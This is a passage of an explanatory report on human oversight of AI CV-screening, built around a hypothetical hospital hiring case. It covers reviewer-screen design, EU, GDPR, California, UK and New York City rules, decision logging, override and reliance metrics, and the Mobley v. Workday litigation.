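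They wanted the screen to make their role clear. Two groups left out accept and reject decisions for individual answers, and the researchers give the example of a "change grading" button without an "accept" button. This stops people from feeling that they must grade everything again. Copying this design in hiring would be risky, because a rejection would stand whenever the reviewer did nothing. A screen for auditing a sample could use it, but a screen for deciding who advances needs a deliberate decision for each applicant.

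A meaningful goal also made the work more satisfying. One participant looked for students whom the AI might wrongly fail and had a better experience than the rest of the group. Another checked only answers with full marks and felt bad about it, because any correction would take points away. A reviewer who reads only the top-ranked candidates can likewise only remove people. If she also read a sample from below the cutoff, she could find someone worth inviting, and the screen could show how many suitable people she has recovered.

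Participants also wanted contact with others doing the same job. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd or funny answers. Recruiters could discuss anonymised CV passages that the software misread, such as "admissions database", to learn what to look for, but they shouldn't share applicants' CVs for fun.

The participants were 20 to 32 years old and designed their screens on paper. Nobody tested whether those screens helped people catch more mistakes. An exam answer also has a marking scheme, which a CV usually lacks.

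### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It gives separate duties to the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, here the hospital. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, with those for employment now due to apply from 2 December 2027.

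| Law | What it requires | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of overreliance, interpret its output, override it and stop it | Due on 2 December 2027 for hiring |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The employer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need, and tell applicants that it uses the system | Due on 2 December 2027 for hiring |
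| AI Act, Article 86 | The employer must explain, on request, the AI's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly affects someone | In a separate chapter from the other two, so employers should check its date in the amended text |
| GDPR, Article 22 | With some exceptions, employers may not make significant decisions solely by automated means. Where they may, applicants can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result | In force since 2018 |
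| California's privacy regulations | Employers that replace human decisions with software must give notice and, with exceptions, a way to opt out | In force since January 2026, with these duties due on 1 January 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | After a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, applicants must get information and a chance to respond, obtain human intervention and contest it | Relevant sections in force since February 2026 |

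The AI Act adds a duty of human oversight that applies even when software only assists a person. Under Article 22 of the GDPR and the California rules, however, enough human involvement takes a decision outside the special rules for automated decisions. This gives an employer a reason to claim that its reviewer is sufficiently involved, even if she only clicks "reject all".

California's regulations count a person as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The hospital's reviewer would not meet the second requirement for files she never opened. The regulations cover only businesses subject to the state's privacy law, so they wouldn't apply to every employer.

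In the EU, a decision may also count as automated before a person clicks to confirm it. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a score that determines whose application a recruiter opens, though the case wasn't about hiring. Under UK law, the test is whether human involvement was meaningful, which is why the ICO could treat the red-rated rejections as solely automated.

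The AI Act divides responsibility for overreliance unevenly between providers (here, the vendor) and deployers (the hospital), according to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The vendor has to enable awareness of automation bias, but the hospital decides whether its reviewer gets six minutes per file or 36 seconds. A warning on the screen won't help much if she has no time to act on it. Article 26's requirement of "necessary support" gives the hospital a reason to treat reviewing time as part of compliance, though the Act sets no minimum.

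### Turning the AI Act into questions

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns the provider's duties into a checklist of 94 items and 488 questions. The researchers developed it with staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, for recruitment software that uses another company's language model. The checklist covers Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's list of technical documentation, so it applies more to the vendor than to the hospital.

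In their example for Article 14, they ask what information and interpretability tools help overseers interpret the output, and they mention feature importance and counterfactuals. A vendor could submit the output of such a tool as evidence. But Kalff and Simbeck found that counterfactuals did not significantly improve HR managers' understanding in any group, so a vendor could answer the question fully and still supply a screen that reviewers misread. A better answer would include results from reviewers who had used the screen.

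Other questions would help the hospital directly. One covers the vendor's assumptions about the features that predict job performance, and comes with a suggestion to remove parts of a CV to see how the score changes. Another covers faults in third-party systems, such as a model update that changes the scores.

Some vendors won't be able to answer. The company behind a general-purpose model must give regulators detailed technical documentation on request, but it owes the vendor only part of that information and can protect trade secrets. Punzi and colleagues argue that this gap also makes oversight harder for the employer. If the vendor doesn't know how the model treats career breaks, the hospital's reviewer can't learn it from the instructions. Under the Act, written agreements are meant to fill such gaps, but a small vendor has little bargaining power with a large AI company. Punzi and colleagues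 leave empirical testing of the checklist to future work, so it isn't yet clear whether it improves oversight.

### Whether reviewers can do what the law assumes

These laws assume that a trained person with enough authority can recognise a bad recommendation. Gaube and colleagues warn that people may be unable to do this in some settings, and that badly designed oversight can make them responsible for harm they cannot prevent. The hiring experiments support that worry. The Joint Research Centre's participants knew that their AI might lead them to discriminate, but still shifted towards its recommendations. Dell'Acqua's recruiters made the 85% AI's decisions worse, and the HR employees studied by Cecil and colleagues did badly when the advice was wrong.

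But these tasks left out much of what a reviewer can contribute. The Joint Research Centre's participants saw six characteristics and couldn't look anything up or ask the applicant a question. In the interviews, they said their strength was judging individual circumstances, which they couldn't show in the experiment. They may overestimate this strength, but the biology graduate's reviewer only needs to notice that a clinic's admissions database contains patient records.

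The assumption is much less plausible for discrimination, because a single file rarely reveals it. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend moving from reliance on individual overseers to a wider system that monitors outcomes.

The hospital should therefore ask its reviewer to check facts and requirements, and make someone else responsible for testing the software for discrimination. If nobody there can do that testing, more training for the reviewer won't solve the problem, and the hospital should not use the software. Under Article 14, overseers are also expected to be able to make that decision.

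## Recording the decision

Anyone testing the hospital's software for discrimination needs a decision log, which records what the system produced, what the reviewer saw and did, and why. A list of the people invited to interview is not enough. The hospital also needs the log if a rejected applicant asks for a reason or sues.

TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail*, which is mainly about AI interviews, argues that an employer should be able to reconstruct what a candidate said, what the AI highlighted, what the recruiter reviewed and where human judgement entered. The record should start with how the employer set up the tool, before the first application arrives. The hospital has more to explain if it uses a score as a cutoff than if the score is one input among several.

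### Produced, displayed and opened

The system's output is the easiest thing to save because the software already stores it, but an investigator can't learn from it what the reviewer knew. For example, the system might produce a score, five evidence passages and a verification flag, while the screen shows only the score and two of the passages. The reviewer then opens one passage. An investigator who has only the output could blame her for ignoring a flag that never appeared on her screen, and one who has only the final decisions could mistake a bulk rejection for careful review.

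The log also has to record which version of the CV, job criteria, model and prompt (the written instructions the model receives) was used, because any of them can change later. If the biology graduate uploads a better CV a week later and the log links to the newest file, it will look as if the software missed a line that wasn't in the CV it screened.

The hospital needs to save the output as well as the versions, because it may not be able to reproduce the output later. In Privacy International's tests, identical CVs could get different scores, and a vendor may have retired the model by the time anyone asks about the decision. Some vendors will refuse to show their prompts, in which case the hospital can log a version number and require the vendor by contract to keep the text.

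The log should record each correction as a new entry, because overwriting the old entry removes the record of the mistake and prevents anyone from learning from it.

### A complete entry for rank 212

Suppose the biology graduate reaches the reviewer through the random sample from below the cutoff. Her entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | No. 187: CV uploaded on 7 September 2026, and form answers |
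| Job criteria | Version 1: quantitative degree or three years' equivalent experience (weight 0.3), SQL (0.4), two years' work with patient records (0.3). Cutoff at rank 40 |
| Model and prompt | Vendor's release 5.2, with the language model's name and date. Prompt version 14 |
| Produced by the system | Experience 0.6 (met), SQL 1 (met), patient records 0.2 (not found). Score 0.64, rank 212 of 400. Recommendation: reject. No verification flags |
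| Route to the reviewer | Random sample from below the cutoff, mixed with the top group |
| Displayed first | The CV and the three requirements, without the system's judgements, score or rank |
| Opened first | CV page 1, for 1 minute 50 seconds. Form answers not opened |
| First judgement | 10:42, reviewer 3: all requirements met, advance |
| Displayed next | Score, rank and "Patient records: not found in the CV or application form", with the closest passage: "Monthly reports from the admissions database in PostgreSQL" |
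| Opened next | That passage in the original CV, for 15 seconds |
| Final action | 10:43, reviewer 3: advance, against the recommendation |
| Reason | Patient records changed from "not found" to "met". Linked passage: "Audit office, 2021–2025. Monthly reports from the admissions database in PostgreSQL" |
| Later corrections | 10:44: score now 0.85, rank 22. Next day: an HR officer searched the other 399 applications for "admissions database" and corrected two of them |

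An auditor can see from this that the graduate lost her place over patient records, that the reviewer decided before seeing the score, and which line of the CV the reviewer relied on. The auditor can also see that the reviewer never opened the form answers, which would matter if the graduate had written there that she reported only on repair costs from 2022.

The entry can't show whether the reviewer read with care, because a page can stay open for almost two minutes while she answers the phone. It also can't show whether the graduate worked in the audit office, will be good at the job, or knows the reviewer. It gives the 0.2 for patient records but not what caused it, and a written reason from the model might not have revealed the cause either. The auditor would have to compare other applicants' entries to find out whether they got the same generous reading of "patient records".

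### Free text, codes and linked evidence

The "Reason" field can take several forms.

| Format | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | "Relevant background, worth a chat" | It can describe a case that nobody foresaw | It is hard to count, and easy to write without reading the file |
| Fixed code | "4: system missed experience" | Someone can count it across thousands of files | Different mistakes end up under one code, and the first code on the menu gets overused |
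| Linked evidence | "Patient records: not found → met", with the line from the CV | Another person can check it in seconds | It can't hold a reason from outside the documents, such as a phone call |

The best default is for reviewers to link to the evidence for their decision, with an optional comment for anything the evidence doesn't show. The software can work out the reason code from the requirement and the reviewer's change. When a candidate is rejected because something is missing, there is no passage to link to, so the reason should name the requirement and the documents the reviewer searched.

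Making the field mandatory doesn't guarantee a real reason. If a reason takes 20 seconds to write, 400 of them take 2 hours and 13 minutes, more than half of the reviewer's time, so she will paste "not a strong match" into most of them. An auditor can look for identical wording, but some repetition is legitimate, for example when 30 people lack the same compulsory licence. The hospital would probably learn more by asking for a full reason in a random tenth of cases and letting the software fill in the other reasons from her changes to the requirement rows.

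Logging only overrides makes agreement the easier choice for reviewers, though some employers may be tempted to do it because overrides look like the decisions that need defending. A reviewer who disagrees with the system has to explain why, and may have to do so again a year later, while one who agrees writes nothing that anyone could question. The log also can't be used to detect overreliance, because every case of overreliance is an agreement and would go unrecorded.

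### Two explanations for a 2% override rate

The override rate is the share of reviewed files in which the reviewer departs from the recommendation. If the system is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer overturns a share *d* of its mistakes and a share *f* of its correct recommendations, then

override rate = (1 − a) × d + a × f

Two hospitals can have the same override rate even if one's reviewer misses far more mistakes. Suppose neither reviewer ever overturns a correct recommendation. At the first hospital, the system is right 98% of the time and the reviewer catches every mistake. At the second, the system is right 80% of the time and the reviewer catches a tenth of the mistakes. Both reviewers override 2% of recommendations, but out of 1,000 files, the first leaves no mistakes and the second leaves 180.

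To tell these two cases apart, the hospital has to check the decisions where the reviewer agreed with the system. A second person could judge 50 of them without seeing the reviewer's decision or the system's recommendation. That person should find no mistakes at the first hospital and about nine at the second. A high override rate is also ambiguous, since the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study evidently overturned many correct recommendations.

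The override rate is probably most useful when broken down by requirement. If reviewers change the patient-records row in 60 files and the SQL row in four, somebody should check the hospital's wording of the patient-records requirement. Comparisons between reviewers are less reliable. They are fair only if the files were assigned at random, and the samples are often small. A reviewer who overrides 4% of recommendations in the long run has a 13% chance of overriding none in a batch of 50.

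Near-instant decisions are also worth checking. A rejection three seconds after the reviewer opened the file is fine if the applicant lacks a compulsory licence, but hard to defend if the job called for a judgement about experience. Reversals after appeal can point to a faulty requirement, but people who appeal aren't typical of those the hospital rejected. If nobody appeals, applicants may not have known they could.

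An auditor looking for discrimination should calculate selection rates for each step separately. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply, and the software puts 12 women and 28 men in the top 40. The reviewer then invites three of the women and seven of the men. She has invited a quarter of each group, but 1.5% of all the women who applied got an interview, compared with 3.5% of the men. The ratio is 0.43, and US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. One vacancy provides too little data to prove anything, so the hospital should pool results from several.

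### Record-keeping rules in the EU, California and New York City

| Rule | What it requires | Minimum period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | The provider must build the system so that it can log events automatically | Logging must be possible throughout the system's lifetime | Due on 2 December 2027 for hiring |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | The provider keeps the automatic logs under its control | Six months | Due on 2 December 2027 for hiring |
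| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | The employer keeps the automatic logs under its control | Six months | Due on 2 December 2027 for hiring |
| California's employment regulations | The employer keeps hiring records, including automated-decision data | Four years | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer gets an independent bias audit at least once a year and publishes a summary | The summary stays online for six months after the tool's last use | Enforced since July 2023 |

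Article 12's detailed list of things to log applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. For hiring, the logs have to help people spot risks and monitor how the system works, but the Article doesn't explicitly require a record of the passages a reviewer opened or her reasons. Punzi and colleagues turn the Article into questions for the vendor, such as which patterns in the output the vendor treats as signs of a risk. Their examples of such patterns include the systematic rejection of people from certain linguistic backgrounds and unexpected shifts in the ranking. As evidence, they suggest logs of inputs, outputs and metadata, and automatic alerts when a fairness measure passes a set limit.

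A hospital that audits its hiring once a year but keeps logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum will be missing the logs from half the year at each audit. The Act lets other laws, particularly on data protection, change the period.

California's four-year retention period comes from its anti-discrimination rules, which are separate from the state's privacy regulations. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) confirms the period and the starting date. The law firm Reed Smith's *California Civil Rights Council Makes Final Revisions to Regulations*, which summarises the rules as they stood shortly before final approval, lists applications and selection criteria among the records to keep. Automated-decision data include data about individual applicants and data reflecting decisions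 or outcomes, according to the National Law Review. Orrick's *California’s New AI Employment Rules* (2025) adds any data used to develop or customise a system for a particular employer.

The vendor may hold much of this, but Littler's *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* notes that the final regulations dropped the retention duty for companies that only sell or provide the systems. An employer that can't export its scores could therefore be responsible for records it doesn't have.

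New York City's law sets no retention period for individual decisions. The auditor compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity, so the audit can miss discrimination by age or disability. For a tool that produces scores, the city's rules require the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. At the hospital, the median is around rank 200 and the cutoff is at 40. If women and men were equally likely to be in the top 200, the ratio of their shares would be a perfect 1, even with only 12 women in the top 40. An audit of the hospital's own log could compare the groups at the real cutoff.

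The law carries penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a state audit in December 2025 found fault with how the city enforces it (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

### Missing records in Mobley v. Workday

In the best-known lawsuit over AI screening, nobody has the whole record. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the HR-software company Workday in February 2023. He says that employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed his claims of disparate impact to proceed. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

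Mobley had no access to any log, so he relied on the rejection emails he had received. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge relied partly on the number of rejections and on their timing, since some arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application. This evidence made automatic rejection plausible enough for the case to continue, but doesn't prove it. A log of when someone opened the file, when they decided and when the email went out could settle the question for each job.

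In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case provisionally allowed people over 40 to join an age-discrimination claim together, and more than 15,000 have done so. Members must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI features. HR Dive reports that the judge also ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on features from HiredScore, a company it bought after the case began. The log should therefore record whether the AI was on for each vacancy.

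Workday asked the court on 10 November 2026 to break up the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says there is no evidence that its AI assessed the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyse age because the data the parties exchanged in discovery don't include it. Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from almost 500 that didn't.

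That last argument is weak evidence about the software. People join a lawsuit about rejection because employers rejected them, so their accounts will mostly describe rejections wherever they applied. Only rejection rates among all applicants could show a difference. The point about missing evidence is stronger and shows how a gap in the records can help the defendant.

The plaintiffs argue that Workday used the same screening logic for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether it harms protected groups. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* describes this as their main argument for suing as a class. Workday replies that each employer configures the tools and decides whom to reject. No court has yet found that the software discriminated. The judge will hear both of Workday's November filings on 9 March 2027.

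Applicant data has been difficult to obtain. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes an order of 29 May 2026 in which a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand. Some third parties the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday instead. The judge also let Workday withhold its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice.

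For the same reason, the three lawyers recommend that other companies run their bias tests under legal direction. This may be good legal advice, but following it makes the tests useless to applicants and outside researchers. The order protected the tests because they served a legal purpose rather than a business one, so employers have little reason to expect the same protection for an everyday decision log.

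*AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), by the law firm CDF Labor Law, advises employers to negotiate rights to their own scoring data and to the results of any bias tests. It warns that keeping only the application forms isn't enough, and that a court or agency may hold a gap in the data against the employer.

A requirement-level log could also help with individual complaints. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that Jill Hughes, another plaintiff, received rejections saying she lacked a minimum requirement she says she met. Workday told ITPro that its customers "maintain full control" of hiring. If employers kept entries like the biology graduate's, each could check whether anyone had opened Hughes's file before its rejection email went out.

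### Privacy for applicants and reviewers

A complete log is also a large store of personal data, mostly about people the employer turned away. If the hospital fills 20 such vacancies a year and keeps everything for four years, it will hold 32,000 applications. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits an employer to the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and a related principle limits how long it may keep that data. A European hospital can't justify keeping applications for four years just by citing California's rule.

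The hospital can avoid most of the conflict by handling the parts of the log separately. It can store each CV once and have the entries refer to it, then delete the CVs when the period for legal claims ends and keep the counts for longer. Data on sex, ethnicity or age need separate storage that the reviewer can't open. Leaving these data out protects privacy, but then nobody can test for discrimination, as the missing age data in Mobley suggest. Free-text comments need particular care, because a reviewer might write "seems to have health problems" and turn a guess into a record.

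The log also records how the reviewer works, including how many seconds she spends on each page. If her manager ranks staff by those seconds, she can open every passage and wait, and the times will no longer show whether she read them. She may also stop overriding the tool if she thinks a high override rate will count against her. In Germany, the works council has a say over technology that can monitor staff. The AI Act also treats AI that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, so a tool that rated reviewers from their clicks could fall under the same rules as the screening system.

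The hospital should tell reviewers what it records and report timings for the team as a whole. It can look at one reviewer's timings when there is a specific reason, such as an appeal by an applicant whose file the reviewer rejected in three seconds. It doesn't need to track mouse or eye movements, which would add a lot of surveillance without showing whether reviewers understood what they read.

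## How studies test oversight interfaces

The hospital's decision log records what the reviewer did with the screen she had, but not whether she would have caught more mistakes with a different one. To find that out, the hospital has to decide what counts as a mistake and then compare screens.

### Six ways to study a screen

| Design | How it works | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
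|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparison | Chance decides which screen each reviewer or file gets | Whether the screen caused a difference | Whether other reviewers, jobs or AI systems would show the same difference |
| Planted errors | Researchers put known mistakes among the AI's recommendations | How many of those mistakes reviewers catch | How often the AI makes such mistakes in real use |
| Before-and-after judgements | Reviewers answer, see the AI's view and answer again | When the AI's view changed an answer | How people behave on a screen that shows the AI's view first |
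| Field logs | Researchers analyse records of real work | What recruiters do under real workloads | Why they did it, or whether they were right |
| Interviews | Reviewers describe their work | Problems that nobody had thought to measure | How common the problems are |
| Co-design | Reviewers help to draw a new screen | What they want and how they see their role | Whether the new screen improves decisions |

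A single study can combine several of these methods. To test whether evidence passages reduce false rejections, the hospital would randomly assign reviewers to a screen with or without the passages and plant the same errors in both. Several of the best-known hiring experiments kept the layout the same and varied the AI's advice. Wilson and colleagues changed how biased the recommendations were, and the Joint Research Centre changed whether the AI used gender and nationality. These two experiments show how bad advice affects people's choices, but not which layout would reduce that effect.

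Interviews can't answer that question either, but they can uncover faults that no experimenter would think to plant. A recruitment director told Surati and colleagues about the scoring guide with an item that didn't belong. The hospital should talk to recruiters before it designs a test, and again afterwards if the results are hard to explain.

### Two screens with the same accuracy

Suppose the hospital tests two screens on the same 100 applications. Each application comes with a recommendation to advance or reject, and the AI is right about 80 of them. Three rates describe what the reviewers do:

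overreliance rate = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations

underreliance rate = right recommendations overruled / all right recommendations

team accuracy = (right recommendations followed + wrong ones overruled) / all recommendations

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 76 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
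| Team accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Overreliance rate | 80% | 40% |
| Underreliance rate | 5% | 15% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| Response bias (c) | −1.24 | −0.39 |

The screens are equally good on accuracy, and neither team does better than the AI would by itself. Screen B is twice as good on overreliance, but that measure leaves out the 12 correct recommendations that its users overruled. Studies often report only some of these measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI. Sixteen measured accuracy, 13 measured overreliance and eight measured underreliance, though some of the others used related measures. Researchers also combine overreliance and underreliance into a sum or a ratio, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). A sum would hide the difference between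 these screens, because both teams made 20 mistakes.

The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Gaube and colleagues describe the monitoring of an AI system as this kind of task. The theory separates how well reviewers can tell right recommendations from wrong ones (sensitivity) from how inclined they are to follow any recommendation (response bias). Let H be the share of right recommendations they follow and F the share of wrong ones. Then

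d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For screen A, d′ is z(0.95) − z(0.80) = 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80. For screen B, it is z(0.85) − z(0.40) = 1.04 + 0.25 = 1.29. A d′ of zero would mean that reviewers follow wrong recommendations as often as right ones. A negative c means that they lean towards following, which both groups do, but the group with screen A much more.

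Screen B's users are better at spotting mistakes, but they are no more accurate overall because they overrule the AI too readily for a system that is right 80% of the time. Under the theory's standard assumptions, they could reach about 83% accuracy by following it more often, while screen A's users could not get above 80.5% however often they followed it. But to reach 83%, screen B's users would have to follow 67% of the wrong recommendations. The level of overreliance that maximizes accuracy can therefore be quite high, so an employer that cares more about false rejections than about wasted interviews shouldn't aim for accuracy alone.

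A hiring study should count wrong rejections separately, because the rates in the table don't show how many suitable applicants were rejected. Suppose ten of the 20 wrong recommendations were to reject suitable applicants and ten were to advance unsuitable ones. Screen A's users might catch four of the wrong rejections and none of the wrong advances, while screen B's users catch two of the wrong rejections and all ten wrong advances. Screen B would still have half the overreliance of screen A, but it would leave eight suitable applicants rejected instead of six.

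### Rare errors and small samples

A planted-error study usually contains far more errors than reviewers would meet at work. Researchers need enough errors to calculate a rate, but this also gives participants a reason to stay alert. If the AI were right 98% of the time, reviewers with screen B's sensitivity who wanted to maximise accuracy would follow about 99% of its mistakes. They could spot errors as well as they did in the test, but they would rarely act on their doubts. The 40% overreliance rate therefore doesn't carry over to a job with fewer mistakes, though sensitivity is more likely to.

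The example's 100 decisions per screen are also too few to show that the two sensitivities differ. The gap is 0.49, but its standard error is about 0.52 even if every decision is independent, so chance could easily produce it. The hospital would need roughly 900 decisions per screen for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. Overreliance differs more clearly, by 40 percentage points, but with only 20 wrong recommendations per screen, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 68 points.

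### Recording a first answer

A reviewer who agrees with the AI may have reached the same conclusion without it. To separate agreement from influence, researchers ask people for an answer before they see the AI's advice and again afterward. Suppose the hospital's reviewers answered twice in this way for the same 100 files, and 70 of their first answers were right.

| First answer | AI | Files | Right in the end, screen A | Right in the end, screen B |
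|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Only the two middle rows, where the reviewer and the AI disagreed at first, reveal anything about the AI's influence. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses one measure for each:

relative AI reliance = switches to a right recommendation / files where only the AI was right at first

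relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / files where only the reviewer was right at first

Relative AI reliance is 20/24, or 83%, for screen A and 12/24, or 50%, for screen B. Relative self-reliance is 29% for screen A and 86% for screen B. The table also shows that in six of the 16 cases where reviewers followed a wrong recommendation on screen A, they had already made the same mistake. The ordinary overreliance rate includes all 16 cases.

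However, asking for a first answer changes the process being tested. The veterinary radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with that advice less often, so a study that does this can underestimate overreliance on a screen that opens with a score. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used this design or a version with more steps. To test a score-first screen, the hospital should have a separate group judge the same files without AI, and use that group's mistakes to estimate what people shown the score would have got wrong without it.

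### Gender ratios in the Jobindex logs

Some outcomes can be measured without a right answer for each file. One is the ratio of selection rates between groups, where 1 means parity. Kaya and Bogers calculated this ratio for women relative to men at successive stages of recruitment for 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex.

| | Seen in a list | Opened | Contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
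| Recruiters who checked it first | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| AI alone | 0.64, all 100 recommended | – | 0.70, if Jobindex had contacted its top candidates automatically |

Both groups of recruiters contacted a more gender-balanced set of people than they had seen. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention leads to fairer choices. That is plausible, but the women in the lists may also have been better matches on average, and the logs are consistent with both explanations. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender in its search results, which makes it harder, though not impossible, for recruiters to balance their choices deliberately.

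The gap between recruiters who checked the AI's list and those who skipped it is less certain than Kaya and Bogers suggest. They report it as 0.063 and call it significant, but the ratios in their table, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by 0.041. The 0.063 figure matches the gap between recruiters who skipped the list and the searches that others made after checking it.

Even if the gap is correct, it might come from the kinds of jobs for which recruiters chose to check the list. Suppose the ratio is 0.9 for office jobs and 0.6 for trades, whether or not the recruiter checks the list. If office jobs make up 80% of the vacancies where recruiters check it and 60% of those where they don't, the average ratios will be 0.84 and 0.78. That gap is larger than the real one, and the list caused none of it. Jobindex could remove this problem by hiding the list for a random half of vacancies.

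The main figures compare contacted candidates with everyone whose CV was online, not with everyone qualified for the job. A site with many vacancies for electricians would therefore contact fewer women even if it treated all electricians equally. The mix of vacancies isn't the whole explanation, because the ratio among electricians was still 0.59. It was 0.73 in childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs, and 2.43 for medical secretaries. An average for the whole site can hide large differences between occupations, in both directions.

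Kaya and Bogers found almost no correlation (0.067) between a vacancy's gender ratio and the share of contacted candidates who responded positively. This is mild evidence against a trade-off between fairness and candidates' interest, but it doesn't rule out one between fairness and suitability.

### The same screen with a different AI

*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment with controls that were not possible at Jobindex. Online workers saw eight real biographies and were asked to pick the four that belonged to a given occupation. The other four came from an easily confused occupation, such as physician instead of surgeon. Each set of eight had the same number of women and men in both occupations. Participants worked alone or with recommendations from one of three models, and the screen looked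 the same with all three.

One model picked candidates at random. The second, a "bag of words" model, weighed the words in each biography without regard to their order, and the third was a small neural network. The table averages the published results over six occupations.

| AI | AI alone correct | People's correct choices | Wrong recommendations people followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.5% | – |
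| Random | 50.2% | 56.5% | 61.6% |
| Bag of words | 82.8% | 71.5% | 76.0% |
| Neural network | 85.2% | 65.7% | 62.0% |

People did better with either trained model than alone, but much worse than the model did by itself. They also did better with the bag-of-words model than with the neural network, which was slightly more accurate. Peng and colleagues suggest that people find the simpler model's choices easier to understand.

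By the measures from the 100-file example, participants seem to have been more willing to follow the bag of words than the neural network, but about equally bad at telling when either was wrong. The averages imply that they overruled about 19% of the bag of words' right recommendations and 30% of the neural network's. Sensitivity was only about 0.2 with either model.

The random model shows why a study needs a group without AI. People followed 62% of its wrong recommendations, which looks like severe overreliance, but their accuracy was barely lower than without AI. They would have misjudged about 42% of the biographies without AI, and the random recommendations steered them towards right answers as often as wrong ones.

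The results for gender are harder to interpret. Working alone, participants identified female paralegals and teachers more accurately than male ones, by 9 and 10 percentage points. With the neural network, neither gap was statistically significant. With the bag-of-words model, participants were 15 points more accurate for female paralegals than for male ones, and 16 points more accurate for male surgeons than for female ones. Peng and colleagues conclude that the neural network reduced human bias and the bag-of-words model increased it. They also describe the network itself as having no significant bias, but their table shows a significant gap for it in three of the six occupations. In addition, a gap can lose statistical significance without shrinking by a significant amount, and the paralegal and teacher gaps were also non-significant with the random model.

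The experiment still gives a good reason to use the same AI when comparing screens. If the hospital introduced a new layout and a new model together, it could credit the layout with a change the model caused. The two models also made different mistakes, and one model's may have been easier for people to notice, so both screens in a test should show the same errors.

### Deciding what the right answer was

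Peng and colleagues knew each person's occupation, so they could mark every choice as right or wrong. There is no equivalent correct answer for whether an applicant is suitable for a job, so researchers use several substitutes, usually called the ground truth. These can give different results for the same applicant.

| Ground truth | What it measures | Who has a result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
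| Expert ratings | Whether specialists think the application meets the requirements | Everyone they rate | Experts disagree and may share a bias |
| Interview progress | Whether the employer wanted to meet the person | Everyone considered | Interview places are limited |
| Job performance | How well the person did the work, usually as judged by a manager | Only people hired | It arrives late, and says nothing about those rejected |
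| A constructed file | Whether the documents contain a fact that researchers added or removed | Everyone in the test | It doesn't show who would be good at the job |

Errors in the ground truth cause errors in the reliance rates. Suppose the experts label 20 of the AI's recommendations as wrong, but five of those were right. A perfect reviewer would follow those five, and her measured overreliance rate would be 25%.

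Interview progress looks more objective because it comes from company records. *RecruitBench*, a Stanford student project by Sood, used it to test AI screening on 1,594 candidates whom recruiters had submitted for 18 start-up jobs. About 31% reached an interview, though the rate ranged from 12% to 53% by job. The best method had an AUC of 0.685, meaning it scored a randomly chosen interviewed candidate above a randomly chosen candidate who was not interviewed 68.5% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and a set of keyword rules scored 54.5%.

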